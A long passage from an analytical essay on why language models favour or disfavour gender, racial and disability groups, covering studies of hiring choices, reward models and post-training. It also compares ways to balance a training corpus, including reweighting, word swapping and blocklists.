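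In the experiments behind *People react more positively to female- than to male-favoring sex differences*, the average man slightly preferred research findings that flatter women, although participants predicted that he would strongly prefer findings that flatter men. The second premise may therefore be less obvious than it seems.

Graso, Reynolds and Aquino (2023), in *Worth the Risk?*, asked 160 Americans about a workplace programme that reduced harassment and other mistreatment by 36% but left some employees offended and in worse psychological health. Half the participants read that these employees were men, and half that they were women. On a scale from 1 to 7, women's average support for the programme was 4.64 when it harmed men and 3.10 when it harmed women. Men's averages were 4.44 and 4.31 respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

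If writers held attitudes like these, they would on average protect women even in a corpus written mostly by men. If men wrote 70% of the text, the average writer would accept harm to men more readily than harm to women by 0.7 × 0.13 + 0.3 × 1.54 = 0.55 points. The average would favour men only if men's preference for men were more than three sevenths as strong as women's preference for women. The participants were not a sample of Reddit's writers, so the 0.55 is only an illustration.

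Men may favour other men more when they compete for status. *Gender bias in special issues* suggests this as one reason women are under-represented in special issues of academic journals, where places are scarce and prestigious. Text about promotions or expertise could therefore contain a preference for men that text about harm does not.

### Blame and sympathy on Reddit and X

In Hou's data, commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to clear a poster of their own gender, after adjusting for the topic and other features of the post. The effect was 5.4 points when the commenter shared the poster's gender but not the gender of the other person in the conflict.

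The 3.18-point estimate combines men's and women's behaviour, so it does not by itself establish the second premise. Because the analysis also adjusts for how commenters treat male posters in general, the estimate is roughly the average of men's preference for men and women's preference for women. It would be about the same if women favoured women by 6.4 points and men had no preference.

Another study of the subreddit, *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales, 2024), compared posters by gender and found that men's odds of being blamed were 2.21 times women's. That works out to blame in about 31% of men's posts and 17% of women's. When the researchers used software to match men's stories with similar ones by women, the gap shrank to 6 percentage points. Among pairs that human readers agreed were similar, it was 3 points, with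 an uncertainty range of −10 to +16. Betti and colleagues attribute the original gap to men posting about more questionable behaviour, rather than to commenters judging men more harshly.

A model could still learn from this text to judge men more harshly. Because commenters blame men more often, it might use the narrator's gender as a shortcut and blame a man more than the commenters would for the same behaviour. This might contribute to Si and colleagues' finding that assistants give men harsher advice, though nobody has tested the link.

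In Reddit comments about politicians, as Marjanovic and colleagues found, there was little preference either way.

On Twitter, too, an author's gender did not reliably predict their attitude to women. *Exploring Gender-Based Toxic Speech on Twitter in Context of the #MeToo movement* (2023) found that both men and women posted hostile tweets, and that men wrote a considerable share of the tweets supporting women. It cites research in which political ideology predicted views of the movement better than gender did. Popular tweets can be very hostile. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) examined 5,000 of the most retweeted tweets addressed to the actress Amber Heard and classified two thirds as misogynistic. One extreme case is weak evidence about Twitter as a whole, but a corpus that favours widely shared posts could contain a lot of such text.

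### A model has no average writer

A base model can continue a post from r/TheRedPill with contempt for women and one from r/TwoXChromosomes with sympathy for them, so the third premise misdescribes it. The mix of authors should matter most when the context gives few clues about who is writing.

A prompt about two job applicants resembles recruitment guides, company policies and articles about discrimination more than it resembles a Reddit thread. Much of that professional and journalistic text describes how employers should behave, so a model may learn the norms people write down about hiring, even if employers often ignore them.

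### What survives post-training

Two papers give some support to the fourth premise. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found correlations above 0.98 between the biases of base models and the biases of the same models after instruction tuning (further training on example requests and answers). *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) scored the expertise in models' answers to prompts that mentioned a demographic group. Instruction tuning generally raised the scores but didn't change the order of the groups much.

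A high correlation shows that post-training preserved the order of the occupations, but it doesn't show that their scores stayed the same. If post-training moved every occupation's score 20 points towards women, the correlation between the old and new scores would still be exactly 1.

Something similar happened in Olmo 3. When the prompt left gender open, Gadhia and colleagues found that the odds of a female character rose to 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage of post-training, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. The margins of error overlap, so most of the change may have come in the first stage. The odds of a woman were still 8.2 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter as for an artist. Similarly, *SPAGBias* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B associated every public space with men before instruction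 tuning and some of them with women afterwards.

These are associations. The best evidence on how post-training changes preferences comes from hiring.

### Two million hiring decisions

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models, 20 post-trained and 9 base. They used public labour statistics on 177 occupations covering nearly half of American employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates with realistic education, experience, grades and skills, and made CVs without names or pronouns.

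Every CV had eight versions, each stating a different combination of gender (man or woman), race (white or black) and disability (disabled or not). The model received the job requirements and two CVs, and chose one by answering "1" or "2". Each model made 70,800 choices, and all the models together made about 2 million.

The two candidates in a pair had different qualifications, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effect of each attribute:

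log[P(choose *i*) / P(choose *j*)] = the sum of each attribute's weight × the difference between *i* and *j* in that attribute

For the post-trained models, the weight for being a woman was 0.119. Since e^0.119 is 1.13, these models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men. In a contest between two such candidates, the woman would win about 53% of the time. The table compares the models with human employers:

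| | Human employers | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | +4% | +3% | +13% |
| Black candidates compared with white | −32% | +2% | +8% |
| Disabled candidates compared with non-disabled | −41% | −3% | −6% |

All 20 post-trained models favoured women, and 18 favoured black candidates. The direction varied between models for disability. Being a woman was worth about as much as one extra year of education. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a separate hiring test, also found that women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men.

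The human figures come from an analysis of 169 experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to real employers and counted the positive replies. An employer can reply to both applicants or to neither, while the models had to choose one. Employers also usually have to infer race from a name, but the models were given it directly. The human results also vary between experiments, and one large experiment with Fortune 500 companies found a racial gap of about 9%, not 32%. The models clearly reverse the direction of human discrimination by race, but the comparison between 4% and 13% for women is less certain.

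### How much post-training added

Wang and colleagues compared ten of the post-trained models with their base versions. In these pairs, post-training raised women's advantage by 396%, black candidates' advantage by 413%, and the penalty for disability by 152%. They conclude that post-training drives these effects.

The percentages are large partly because the effects in the base models were tiny. In a contest between otherwise identical candidates, post-training raised a woman's chance of winning from 50.6% to 53.2%.

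The base models also struggled with the task. Their choices barely depended on qualifications, and the researchers excluded one base model because it needed too many attempts to give valid answers. If a model often answers at random, all the weights in the regression shrink, including the one for gender. Post-training could then raise them all simply by teaching the model to do the task. The weights in the ten pairs can be used to check this:

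| | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 0.026 | 0.126 | 396% |
| Being black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 413% |
| Being disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 152% |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 352% |
| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 326% |
| Better general skills | 0.074 | 0.304 | 310% |
| Better grades | 0.142 | 0.496 | 249% |
| Having technology skills | 0.088 | 0.295 | 235% |

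Being a woman was worth 1.2 years of education before post-training and 1.3 years afterwards. Relative to the five qualifications, women's advantage grew by 10% to 48%, far less than 396%, and the penalty for disability shrank by 25% to 44%. Most of the 396% increase therefore probably comes from the models getting better at comparing candidates. Job applicants will still face the full effect, because employers use post-trained models.

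The results for different occupations suggest that post-training did add a preference for women. In jobs with average pay, the base models' weight for being a woman was about zero where there were the fewest women and about 0.05 where there were the most. Greater ability alone would multiply these weights, so a weight near zero would stay near zero. But after post-training, the weight was about 0.11 even in the jobs with the fewest women. The base estimate is uncertain, but even the top of its margin of error, multiplied by 4.5 (the factor by which the weight of education rose), gives only 0.08.

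Post-training shifted preferences towards women by about the same amount in jobs with many women as in jobs with few. It seems to have added a general lean towards women while leaving the differences between occupations mostly in place.

The base models' results also count against the original argument. If men's writing made models favour men, the effect should be clearest before post-training, but the base models leaned slightly towards women. However, base models also train on text written by other language models. Olmo 3's corpus includes flashcards that a language model wrote from Reddit posts, and recent web pages contain chatbot answers, so some of the lean could come from earlier assistants.

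### Group mentions in Olmo 3's data

To explain why disabled candidates did worse, Wang and colleagues examined the 2.15 million example answers used to post-train Olmo 3. About 110,000 of them concern safety, such as how to respond to harmful requests. Of these, 5.8% mention gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability. The gap is wider among examples about how people treat each group, where disability appears 22% less often than gender and 33% less often than race. Among examples that argue for a group's equality, those figures are 34% and 40%.

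The researchers also changed one label at a time in a CV and measured how far this moved Olmo 3's internal activations towards choosing that candidate. In the model's final layer, post-training increased the effect of being a woman or black and reduced the effect of being disabled.

These counts fit the result for disability, but three groups are too few to establish a pattern. The counts also don't match the results for gender and race, since race appeared more often than gender in both narrower categories but women had a larger advantage than black candidates across the models.

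Gadhia and colleagues looked for a simpler explanation in the same example answers. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and people in the occupations they studied were mostly male. They conclude that neither fact explains why the model wrote about more women after this stage. Removing the examples about one group and repeating the post-training would be a much better test than counting words.

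### Norms of protecting women

One rival explanation is that models learn a preference for women from people. Psychologists call the tendency to protect women from harm "moral chivalry", after the experiments in *Moral Chivalry* (FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues, 2016). In one, participants imagined pushing a bystander off a bridge to save several people from a runaway trolley. *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals* reports that they were seven times as likely to choose to push a man as a woman, and also mentions research that found no bias or a bias in favour of men.

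The tendency extends beyond imaginary deaths. *A feminine advantage in the domain of harm* (Graso and Reynolds, 2024) describes an experiment in which people gave up more money to spare a woman painful shocks than to spare a man. The paper discusses possible causes, including women's role in reproduction, stereotypes and the success of feminist movements.

A model could also learn a protective norm from text even if no writer valued women more than men. Men commit most physical violence, so a corpus will contain many male attackers. People also tend to assume that victims are female. In another experiment that Graso and Reynolds describe, participants watched animated triangles interact. The more they saw a triangle as a victim, the more likely they were to classify it as female. A model that associates victims with women and attackers with men might judge harm to women more severely than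 harm to men.

Bolzoni and Capraro suggest that models may be amplifying moral chivalry, a human intuition, from their training text, but say that their data cannot confirm it. The idea fits the questions about abuse better than it fits hiring, because choosing a woman for a job does little to protect her. It also does not explain why models favour black candidates. Written norms against discrimination could explain the preferences for both women and black candidates, but models should then have favoured disabled candidates too, and they did not.

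### Reward models and raters

Post-training often uses a reward model, a language model that developers train on people's comparisons of answers so that it can score new ones. The assistant then learns to give answers that score highly. The reward model could pick up preferences between groups from the people who compared the answers. It could also carry them over from pretraining, because it starts out as an ordinary language model.

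Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models inherit some values from the pretrained models they are built on. They compared ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about agency, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about communion, such as "love". One developer had trained a reward model on each base using the same preference comparisons. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version "Love".

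The pretrained models had the same difference. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Other researchers had trained a pair on more than 630,000 comparisons, and it still had a large gap, possibly because their method was designed to preserve more of the original model.

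They did not test preferences between men and women. A reward model that gives the word "love" a high score does not necessarily score a woman's CV above a man's, even though people stereotypically associate communion with women and agency with men.

More direct tests don't show a shared preference for women. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gave a reward model identical answers to prompts that differed only in a person's gender or race. The answers scored about 0.24 higher when the prompt described a man rather than a woman, and higher by about the same amount when it described a white person rather than a Black person.

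Giving every answer to a man's question the same bonus may have little effect on the finished assistant. GRPO, a common training method, compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so a bonus they all share cancels out. An extra reward for tailoring answers to men or women does not cancel out, and the paper also found evidence of such a reward.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models trained on partly overlapping comparisons and found no common direction of gender bias on Winogender. It concludes that the direction depends mostly on the individual training run, not on the preference data. If the raters' shared attitudes had a strong influence, the five models' biases should have been more similar. But Winogender tests which pronouns a model matches with an occupation, so it may miss a preference between two job candidates.

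None of these studies compared reward models trained on men's and women's judgements, so we don't know whether the raters' gender matters. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) offers a suitable test. It puts "I am a woman" or "I am a man" before the same answer and compares the scores. Researchers could apply it to reward models trained on the same raters' judgements but built on different base models, and to ones built on the same base model but trained on different raters' judgements.

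### Overcorrection

Developers know about the stereotypes in web text and train models to avoid them, but this training may go too far. *When Inclusion Turns Upside-Down* (Maier, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Fulgu and Capraro asked OpenAI's models to imagine who wrote a childish sentence. GPT-3.5 attributed sentences about stereotypically masculine things, such as action figures, to girls about half the time, but almost never attributed feminine ones to boys. It attributed "I drew a boy with blonde curls" to a girl nine times out of ten, and five of its nine explanations mentioned diversity. These explanations are weak evidence, since models' accounts of whether gender influenced their answers are often wrong.

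Bolzoni and Capraro repeated the test on ten newer models. Only two still attributed masculine sentences to girls more often than feminine ones to boys. Three did the reverse, and five showed no significant difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 were among the three that did the reverse, yet both rated abusing a man as far more acceptable than abusing a woman. GPT-5.5 treated the sentences evenly but had a five-point gap between its ratings for abusing a man and abusing a woman. So a model can rate abuse of women as less acceptable than abuse of men without overcorrecting stereotypes about women.

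In hiring, the evidence for overcorrection is mixed. Wang and colleagues found no sign that women's advantage was largest in jobs where women are scarce, as it should be if models were compensating for their absence. Instead, women's advantage increased with an occupation's pay, a pattern introduced by post-training. But instructions can cause models to overcorrect. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, a prompt meant to reduce bias made LLaMA 13B up to three times as likely to hire women as men.

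### Artefacts of the test

The design of a test can also create or enlarge a preference. The CVs in Wang's study state the candidate's gender, race and disability status near the top. A model may have learned that such details usually appear in discussions of discrimination, and so respond differently than it would to an ordinary CV. The order of the candidates had no significant effect, so it does not explain the preference. Repeating the experiment with names instead of labels would show how much the labels matter, although names can also suggest age or class.

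### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about base models, and about copies of one model trained on text from different platforms:

| Explanation | Base model | Copies trained on different platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Men's text favours men | Favours men | More men's text means a stronger preference for men |
| Protective norms in text | Favours women, especially when someone may be harmed | Preferences follow the attitudes in the text, whoever wrote it |
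| Post-training data and raters | Little preference for women | Similar preferences after identical post-training |
| Values inherited by reward models | Already has the preference | Differences survive identical post-training |
| Overcorrection | Follows stereotypes | All move away from stereotypes after post-training, some too far |
| Artefacts of the test | Preference changes with the wording | Wording matters more than platform |

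More than one explanation could be true. Protective norms could explain the base models' slight lean towards women, and post-training could then have strengthened it. But the base models favoured women mainly in jobs that women usually do, which an ordinary stereotype would also explain. Asking base models as well as assistants about harm would distinguish protective norms from stereotypes better than asking about hiring does.

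There is much less evidence about platforms. Grok's mixed results cannot settle the question, because its post-training could have hidden any effect of text from X. In a cleaner experiment, researchers would continue pretraining separate copies of one open base model on equal amounts of text, one copy each for Reddit, X and news sites, then give every copy the same post-training. They could measure each copy's preferences before and after post-training.

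## What a balanced corpus would be, and how a corpus is adjusted

Developers have to choose a corpus even though nobody has settled why models prefer some groups to others. A developer who wants a balanced corpus must first decide which of authorship, mentions and roles to balance, because balancing one may leave the others unchanged.

### Four possible targets

| Target | Requirement | What can still be uneven |
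|---|---|---|
| Proportional authorship | Each group writes a share of the tokens equal to its share of the population | Topics, mentions and roles |
| Equal mention | The text refers to men and women equally often | The roles in which men and women appear |
| Agreement with statistics | Women's share of the nurses in the text matches their share of real nurses, and so on for other roles | The overall ratio of men to women |
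| No link between gender and role | Women's share is the same in every role | The overall ratio of men to women |

A corpus that mentions 500 nurses, 90% of them women, and 500 engineers, 90% of them men, refers to men and women equally often but links gender to role very strongly. A corpus in which 70% of the people in every role are men has no link between gender and role, but it mentions men far more often. Equal mention removes the general part of the log-odds of "he" over "she" and leaves the part that depends on context, while making gender independent of role does the opposite.

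Proportional authorship doesn't guarantee any of the other kinds of balance. In the earlier example, cutting men's share of the text from 70% to 50% lowered the male share of pronouns only from 62% to 60%.

The targets also conflict. Suppose 90% of a country's nurses are women. A corpus that matches this statistic teaches a model to predict "she" after "the nurse said that", while a corpus with no link between gender and role does not. The first model would be more useful for estimating how many of a hospital's nurses will take maternity leave, and the second would be better at drafting references for nurses whose gender isn't given. Matching a corpus to statistics also requires choosing a country and a year.

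Text about prostate cancer is mostly about men because nearly all patients are men, though some are transgender women. Mentioning men and women equally within this topic would require many false sentences. A developer could still make mentions equal across the whole corpus, for example by including more text about ovarian cancer.

Historical fact limits how far a developer can balance the history books in a corpus, but the balance also depends on which subjects writers choose. Every American president so far has been a man, so an accurate history of the presidency will mostly use "he". An accurate history of the Second World War can be about generals or about women in munitions factories. Adding more books about these women would bring a corpus closer to equal mention without falsifying anything.

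A corpus could meet the first two targets, or even all the targets that are compatible with one another, and still describe women with contempt, so equal tone would be a further target. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025) argues that developers can delete openly toxic sentences one by one, but should balance milder bias. For example, a sentence about a caring nurse called Anna is harmless by itself, and contributes to a stereotype only if the corpus has few sentences about caring nurses called Adam.

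### The case for leaving the corpus alone

A developer might reasonably pretrain on an unadjusted corpus, then use post-training to set the behaviour they want. Every target for balance involves a judgement that some users will reject, and a model trained without any sexist text may be bad at recognising it.

The best evidence for this approach concerns toxicity. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few restrictions. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. One was steering, which shifts the model's internal activations away from toxicity while it writes. The table gives the toxicity of the models' answers to one set of prompts, from 0 to 100:

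| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan text made the uncorrected model more toxic, but every correction then worked better. Li and colleagues found that the text also gave the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which may be why toxicity was easier to suppress. Steering became less effective again with more than 10% 4chan text. Strong steering also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

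This result is compatible with that of Trhlik and colleagues, who found that deleting toxic sentences reduced bias, because they did not correct their models afterwards. But this result may not extend to mention skew. A model can learn to recognise an insult from individual sentences, but a surplus of "he" exists only across many sentences. The argument for leaving sexist comments in the corpus is therefore stronger than the argument for leaving an uneven mix of pronouns.

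### Reweighting

Reweighting makes some documents count more than others. Each group's weight is

weight = target share / observed share

If men wrote 70% of the text and the target is 50%, men's documents get a weight of 0.50/0.70 = 0.71 and women's get 0.50/0.30 = 1.67. The training software can multiply each document's loss by its weight, or sample each document in proportion to its weight.

The corpus then holds less information than its size suggests, because it depends more heavily on fewer documents. Survey statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

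effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For 100 documents of equal length, 70 of them by men, the weights add up to 100 and their squares to 119. The effective sample size is 100²/119 = 84, so an average calculated from the weighted documents is about as precise as one from 84 equally weighted documents. When the target is 50/50 and men's share is *p*, the effective share of the original is 4p(1 − p). The table compares this with discarding men's documents until the numbers are equal:

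| Men/women in the corpus | Weight for men | Weight for women | Effective sample | Text left after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 96% | 80% |
| 70/30 | 0.71 | 1.67 | 84% | 60% |
| 80/20 | 0.63 | 2.50 | 64% | 40% |
| 90/10 | 0.56 | 5.00 | 36% | 20% |

These percentages are only a rough guide to what a language model loses, because it learns much more than one average. But they show why reweighting loses little when a corpus is moderately uneven and much more when it is very uneven. In the 90/10 corpus, the model would see each woman's document nine times as often as each man's. It would learn less from each repetition and might start to memorise particular posts. In Trhlik's experiment, duplicating random sentences was enough to lower the model's language skills.

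Reweighting also needs author labels, and wrong labels make it less effective. Suppose a method correctly labels 80% of men and 80% of women in the 70/30 corpus. It labels 62% of the documents as men's. Weighting the two labels to 50/50 reduces men's true share only to 64%, because many documents labelled as women's are by men. A developer who knew the error rates could reach a true 50/50 by giving documents labelled as women's 75% of the total weight, but the effective sample would then be 63% of the original, instead of the 84% possible with correct labels.

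If the labels come from a classifier that relies on topic, reweighting would give less weight to women who write about football and more to women who write about stereotypically female subjects. The corpus might end up with more even authorship but more stereotyped topics.

Most social media text has no usable label. Thelwall and Stuart could assign a gender to only 4.9% of Reddit comments. If men wrote 70% of all comments, balancing only the labeled ones would reduce men's overall share to 69%. Even if every Reddit comment were labeled correctly, balancing them would barely change a large corpus. Reddit supplies about 3% of Dolma's tokens, so cutting men's share of those tokens from 70% to 50% would lower men's share of the whole corpus by about 0.6 percentage points.

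### Swapping the gendered words

In counterfactual augmentation, software finds sentences with gendered words or names and makes copies in which it replaces those words or names with their counterparts. In an example from *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, "the guy programmed at his computer" becomes "the woman programmed at her computer". The method doesn't require any information about authors.

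In the two-sided version, the developer keeps both the original sentence and the new one. If every gendered word has a counterpart, men and women then appear equally often in every role, so they are mentioned equally and gender is no longer linked to role. This also balances insults, since a sentence about stupid women gets a copy about stupid men. The drawback is a longer and more repetitive corpus, as in Trhlik's experiment. In the one-sided version, the new sentence replaces the original, so the corpus stays the same size.

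Swapping gendered words often goes wrong. "Her" can correspond to "his" or "him", depending on the sentence. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) gave an existing program a sentence about a woman kissing her friend's cheek, and the output began "he bent over to kiss him friends cheek". A second program left the sentence unchanged.

Swapped text can be grammatical and still make no sense. In the same paper, a passage about Queen Victoria's reluctance to marry became one about King Victor, whose future husband was still called Albert. Qian and colleagues accept such false statements in fairness research, but warn against using the method where facts matter, such as in training a system to detect misinformation.

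Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, measured how often swaps go wrong in realistic text from news, Wikipedia and other web pages. One of the researchers checked 100 sentences for each method and attribute. Simple word swapping was correct in 40% of sentences for gender, 23% for age and 6% for religion. A more careful version skipped sentences that seemed to be about history or politics, and used language models to choose the new words and check the result. It was correct in 77% of sentences for gender, 78% for age and 46% for religion, including sentences it correctly left unchanged.

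The extra care limited how much text the method could change. For religion, it altered 1,200 sentences, compared with 6,100 for simple swapping, and the imbalance between religions fell by only 7%. Gender is easier because writers use "he" and "she" even when gender is irrelevant, but usually mention someone's religion only when it matters. The method also skips text about history, which therefore still mentions more men than women. A developer who uses it has in effect chosen factual accuracy over equal mention.

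Fewer changes can also bring a corpus closer to balance. Male words made up 72% of the gendered words in Görge's corpus. Simple swapping changed 190,000 sentences and left a 62/38 split, while the careful method changed 80,000 and left 58/42. The simple method replaced male words with female ones in half of the sentences it could change. Replacing half of the male words would make about 64% of the gendered words female, so the method probably overshot and left a female majority.

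### What models learn from swapped text

FairBERTa, which Qian and colleagues built at Facebook in 2022, was the first large language model trained from the start on text rewritten in this way. They paid 524 people to help produce 98,583 examples in which someone's gender, race or age had changed, and trained a model on these to do the rewriting. This model then went through the 160 gigabytes of text behind RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. In each passage of 256 tokens, it picked a word that identified someone's group, and changed that person's group throughout the passage. The results for the two models were mixed:

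| Test (score with no bias) | RoBERTa | FairBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender (0%) | 40.6% | 35.7% |
| HolisticBias, race (0%) | 28.4% | 27.6% |
| HolisticBias, age (0%) | 36.4% | 41.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender (50%) | 55.0% | 51.5% |
| CrowS-Pairs, race (50%) | 53.9% | 57.6% |
| CrowS-Pairs, age (50%) | 66.7% | 63.2% |
| Association tests with a significant result (0%) | 60.0% | 36.7% |

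FairBERTa showed less gender bias than RoBERTa on both tests that measured gender separately, but the two tests gave conflicting results for race and age. FairBERTa averaged 84.7 on six language tasks and RoBERTa averaged 84.3, so the scores show no loss of general ability from the rewriting.

Trhlik and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 with a small model and about 1/800 of the processor time. Rewriting the text reduced bias more than simple word swapping did, and the model's language skills improved slightly. The researchers suggest that rewriting adds variety, while swapping mostly adds near-duplicates. Their model, like FairBERTa, fills in hidden words, so it may not behave like a chatbot.

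Görge and colleagues tested newer models that predict the next token. They took three models that had already finished pretraining, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and trained them further on a small set of about 19 million tokens. They also did something that many earlier studies had left out, which was to train a copy of each model on the unedited text. Before swapping words, they had removed strongly stereotyped sentences from the edited versions. The table shows the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B. The first two columns give women's share when it completed sentences such as "The nurse is a", converted from the paper's bias scores:

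| Further training | Women in stereotypically male jobs | Women in stereotypically female jobs | CrowS-Pairs (50% = no bias) | General ability (HellaSwag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 71% | 64.1% | 60.0% |
| Unedited text | 20% | 60% | 60.3% | 53.6% |
| Simple swaps | 64% | 85% | 63.1% | 54.0% |
| Careful swaps | 47% | 74% | 62.5% | 54.6% |

Training on unedited text (the second row) reduced the CrowS-Pairs score more than training on swapped text did, and it damaged the model's general ability slightly more, so neither effect came from the swaps.

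Careful swaps did change the job completions, raising women's share by about 28 points in stereotypically male jobs and about 14 points in stereotypically female ones, compared with unedited text. The gap between the two kinds of job shrank from 40 points to 27. The swaps therefore weakened the link between gender and role, but they also shifted the model's answers towards women overall, which made its answers about stereotypically female jobs more one-sided. Görge and colleagues attribute this shift to swapping only from men to women. Swapping in both directions should avoid the problem, although they did not test it.

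### What blocklists remove

Filtering deletes text from a corpus, and the side effects can be larger than the developer expects. The best-documented case is C4, whose makers deleted any page containing a word from a list of obscene and sexual terms. The list was originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting those terms.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without the blocklist and found that it had removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the others, as expected, since a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. When the researchers grouped 100,000 deleted pages by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, law and politics.

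Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be deleted. The researchers read some of the deleted pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or not sexual. Some of these pages were about same-sex marriage.

Dodge and colleagues also used software to classify each page by dialect. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. The software learned these labels from tweets and census data about where the tweets came from. The labels describe a page's dialect, not its author, so the software would classify a black lawyer's formal article as white-aligned.

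The blocklist was not the main reason these dialects are scarce in C4. Only 0.07% of its pages are in African American English, and restoring the deleted pages would raise this to about 0.11%. A developer who wanted much more text in this dialect would have to add other sources.

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to filter web text. They did not measure how blocklists affect men's and women's writing, and they consider it infeasible and ethically questionable to determine who wrote a web page. That objection also applies to reweighting a corpus by author gender, unless people have stated their own gender.

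### Neutral pronouns and added sources

Another option is to remove gender from the text. In *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) took a corpus of 250 million tokens and replaced "he" and "she" with "they" and 91 gendered nouns with neutral ones, then trained word embeddings on the original and rewritten versions.

In one of their examples, a fireman called Zachary avoids commitments because of conflict between his parents. After the rewriting, Zachary is a firefighter, but the sentence continues "since their parents' relationship was marked by conflict, they are opposed to commitments". Readers could now think the parents are the ones opposed to commitments.

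The benefits were modest. In all five association tests for gender, the raw difference between male and female associations shrank by 5% to 22%. But the WEAT divides this difference by the spread of the scores, and that result fell clearly in only one test and rose in two. The rewriting also left the model with no information about the words "he" and "she", a serious gap for any model that has to process ordinary text. Bartl and Leavy suggest rewriting only some pronouns, or only those where "he" refers to a person of any gender.

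Switching to neutral pronouns also leaves other gendered words in the text. Görge and colleagues found that about 65% of the gendered words remaining in a rewritten version of their corpus were male, compared with 72% before the rewrite.

Adding sources avoids false or awkward sentences, because people wrote the new text. But to move a corpus from 70% men's writing to 50% without removing anything, a developer must add women's writing equal to 40% of the original corpus, or about 2.4 trillion tokens for a corpus of 5.9 trillion. A small addition can still change the content of the training text about a particular subject or group.

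Text added to balance a corpus also changes its mix of subjects and opinions. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words near "Jewish" and "Arab" in C4. The positive share was 7.5 percentage points higher near "Jewish" than near "Arab" in the whole corpus and 4.5 points higher in New York Times articles, but there was no gap in Al Jazeera articles. Adding more articles from either source would reduce this imbalance but could create others. Garimella's experiments on BERT suggest that adding more women's writing would weaken some stereotypes, though they did not separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of its topics.

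### Changing the training instead

A developer can also leave the corpus unchanged and stop training early. Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, tested saved checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. They showed it WinoBias sentences and asked for the gender of one of the workers, with "male", "female" and "not specified" as options. A little over halfway through training, the model began to do better when the correct answer was "male" than when it was "female". Stopping at that point would have reduced this performance gap by 92.5%, while lowering accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage by 1.7%.

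This is a very good trade if it holds up, but I doubt it for several reasons. Patel and colleagues chose the stopping point using the same test on which they report the gain, and an older measure of stereotyping showed no visible change at that point. The accuracy figure comes from one fairly simple task, and the second half of training may matter more for other tasks. In Trhlik's small models, bias appeared early and then levelled off while language skills kept improving, so stopping early would have sacrificed language ability for little reduction in bias.

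Another method penalises a model during training for linking neutral words with gender. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, tried this on small models. With a weak penalty, the gender associations in the models' output followed those in the training text less closely, and the models predicted text almost as well as before. Stronger penalties mostly worked less well and eventually made the models unstable.

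### How to tell whether an adjustment worked

An adjustment can improve a score without achieving its purpose, so a developer should test it on data that was not used to choose it. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual test datasets. WinoBias uses sentences built from templates, paid online workers wrote the sentence pairs in CrowS-Pairs, and experts wrote the questions in BBQ, which covers nine kinds of social group. Zhang and colleagues warn that such tests contain biases of their own, and most exist only in English.

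The test must also fit the target. WinoBias counts any link between gender and occupation as a fault, so a model trained on a corpus that matches employment statistics should score badly on it. None of these tests shows whether a model would choose fairly between two job applicants.

Görge's results show why the comparison should include a model trained on the same amount of unedited text. The comparison should also measure general ability on several tasks and include several runs of each version.

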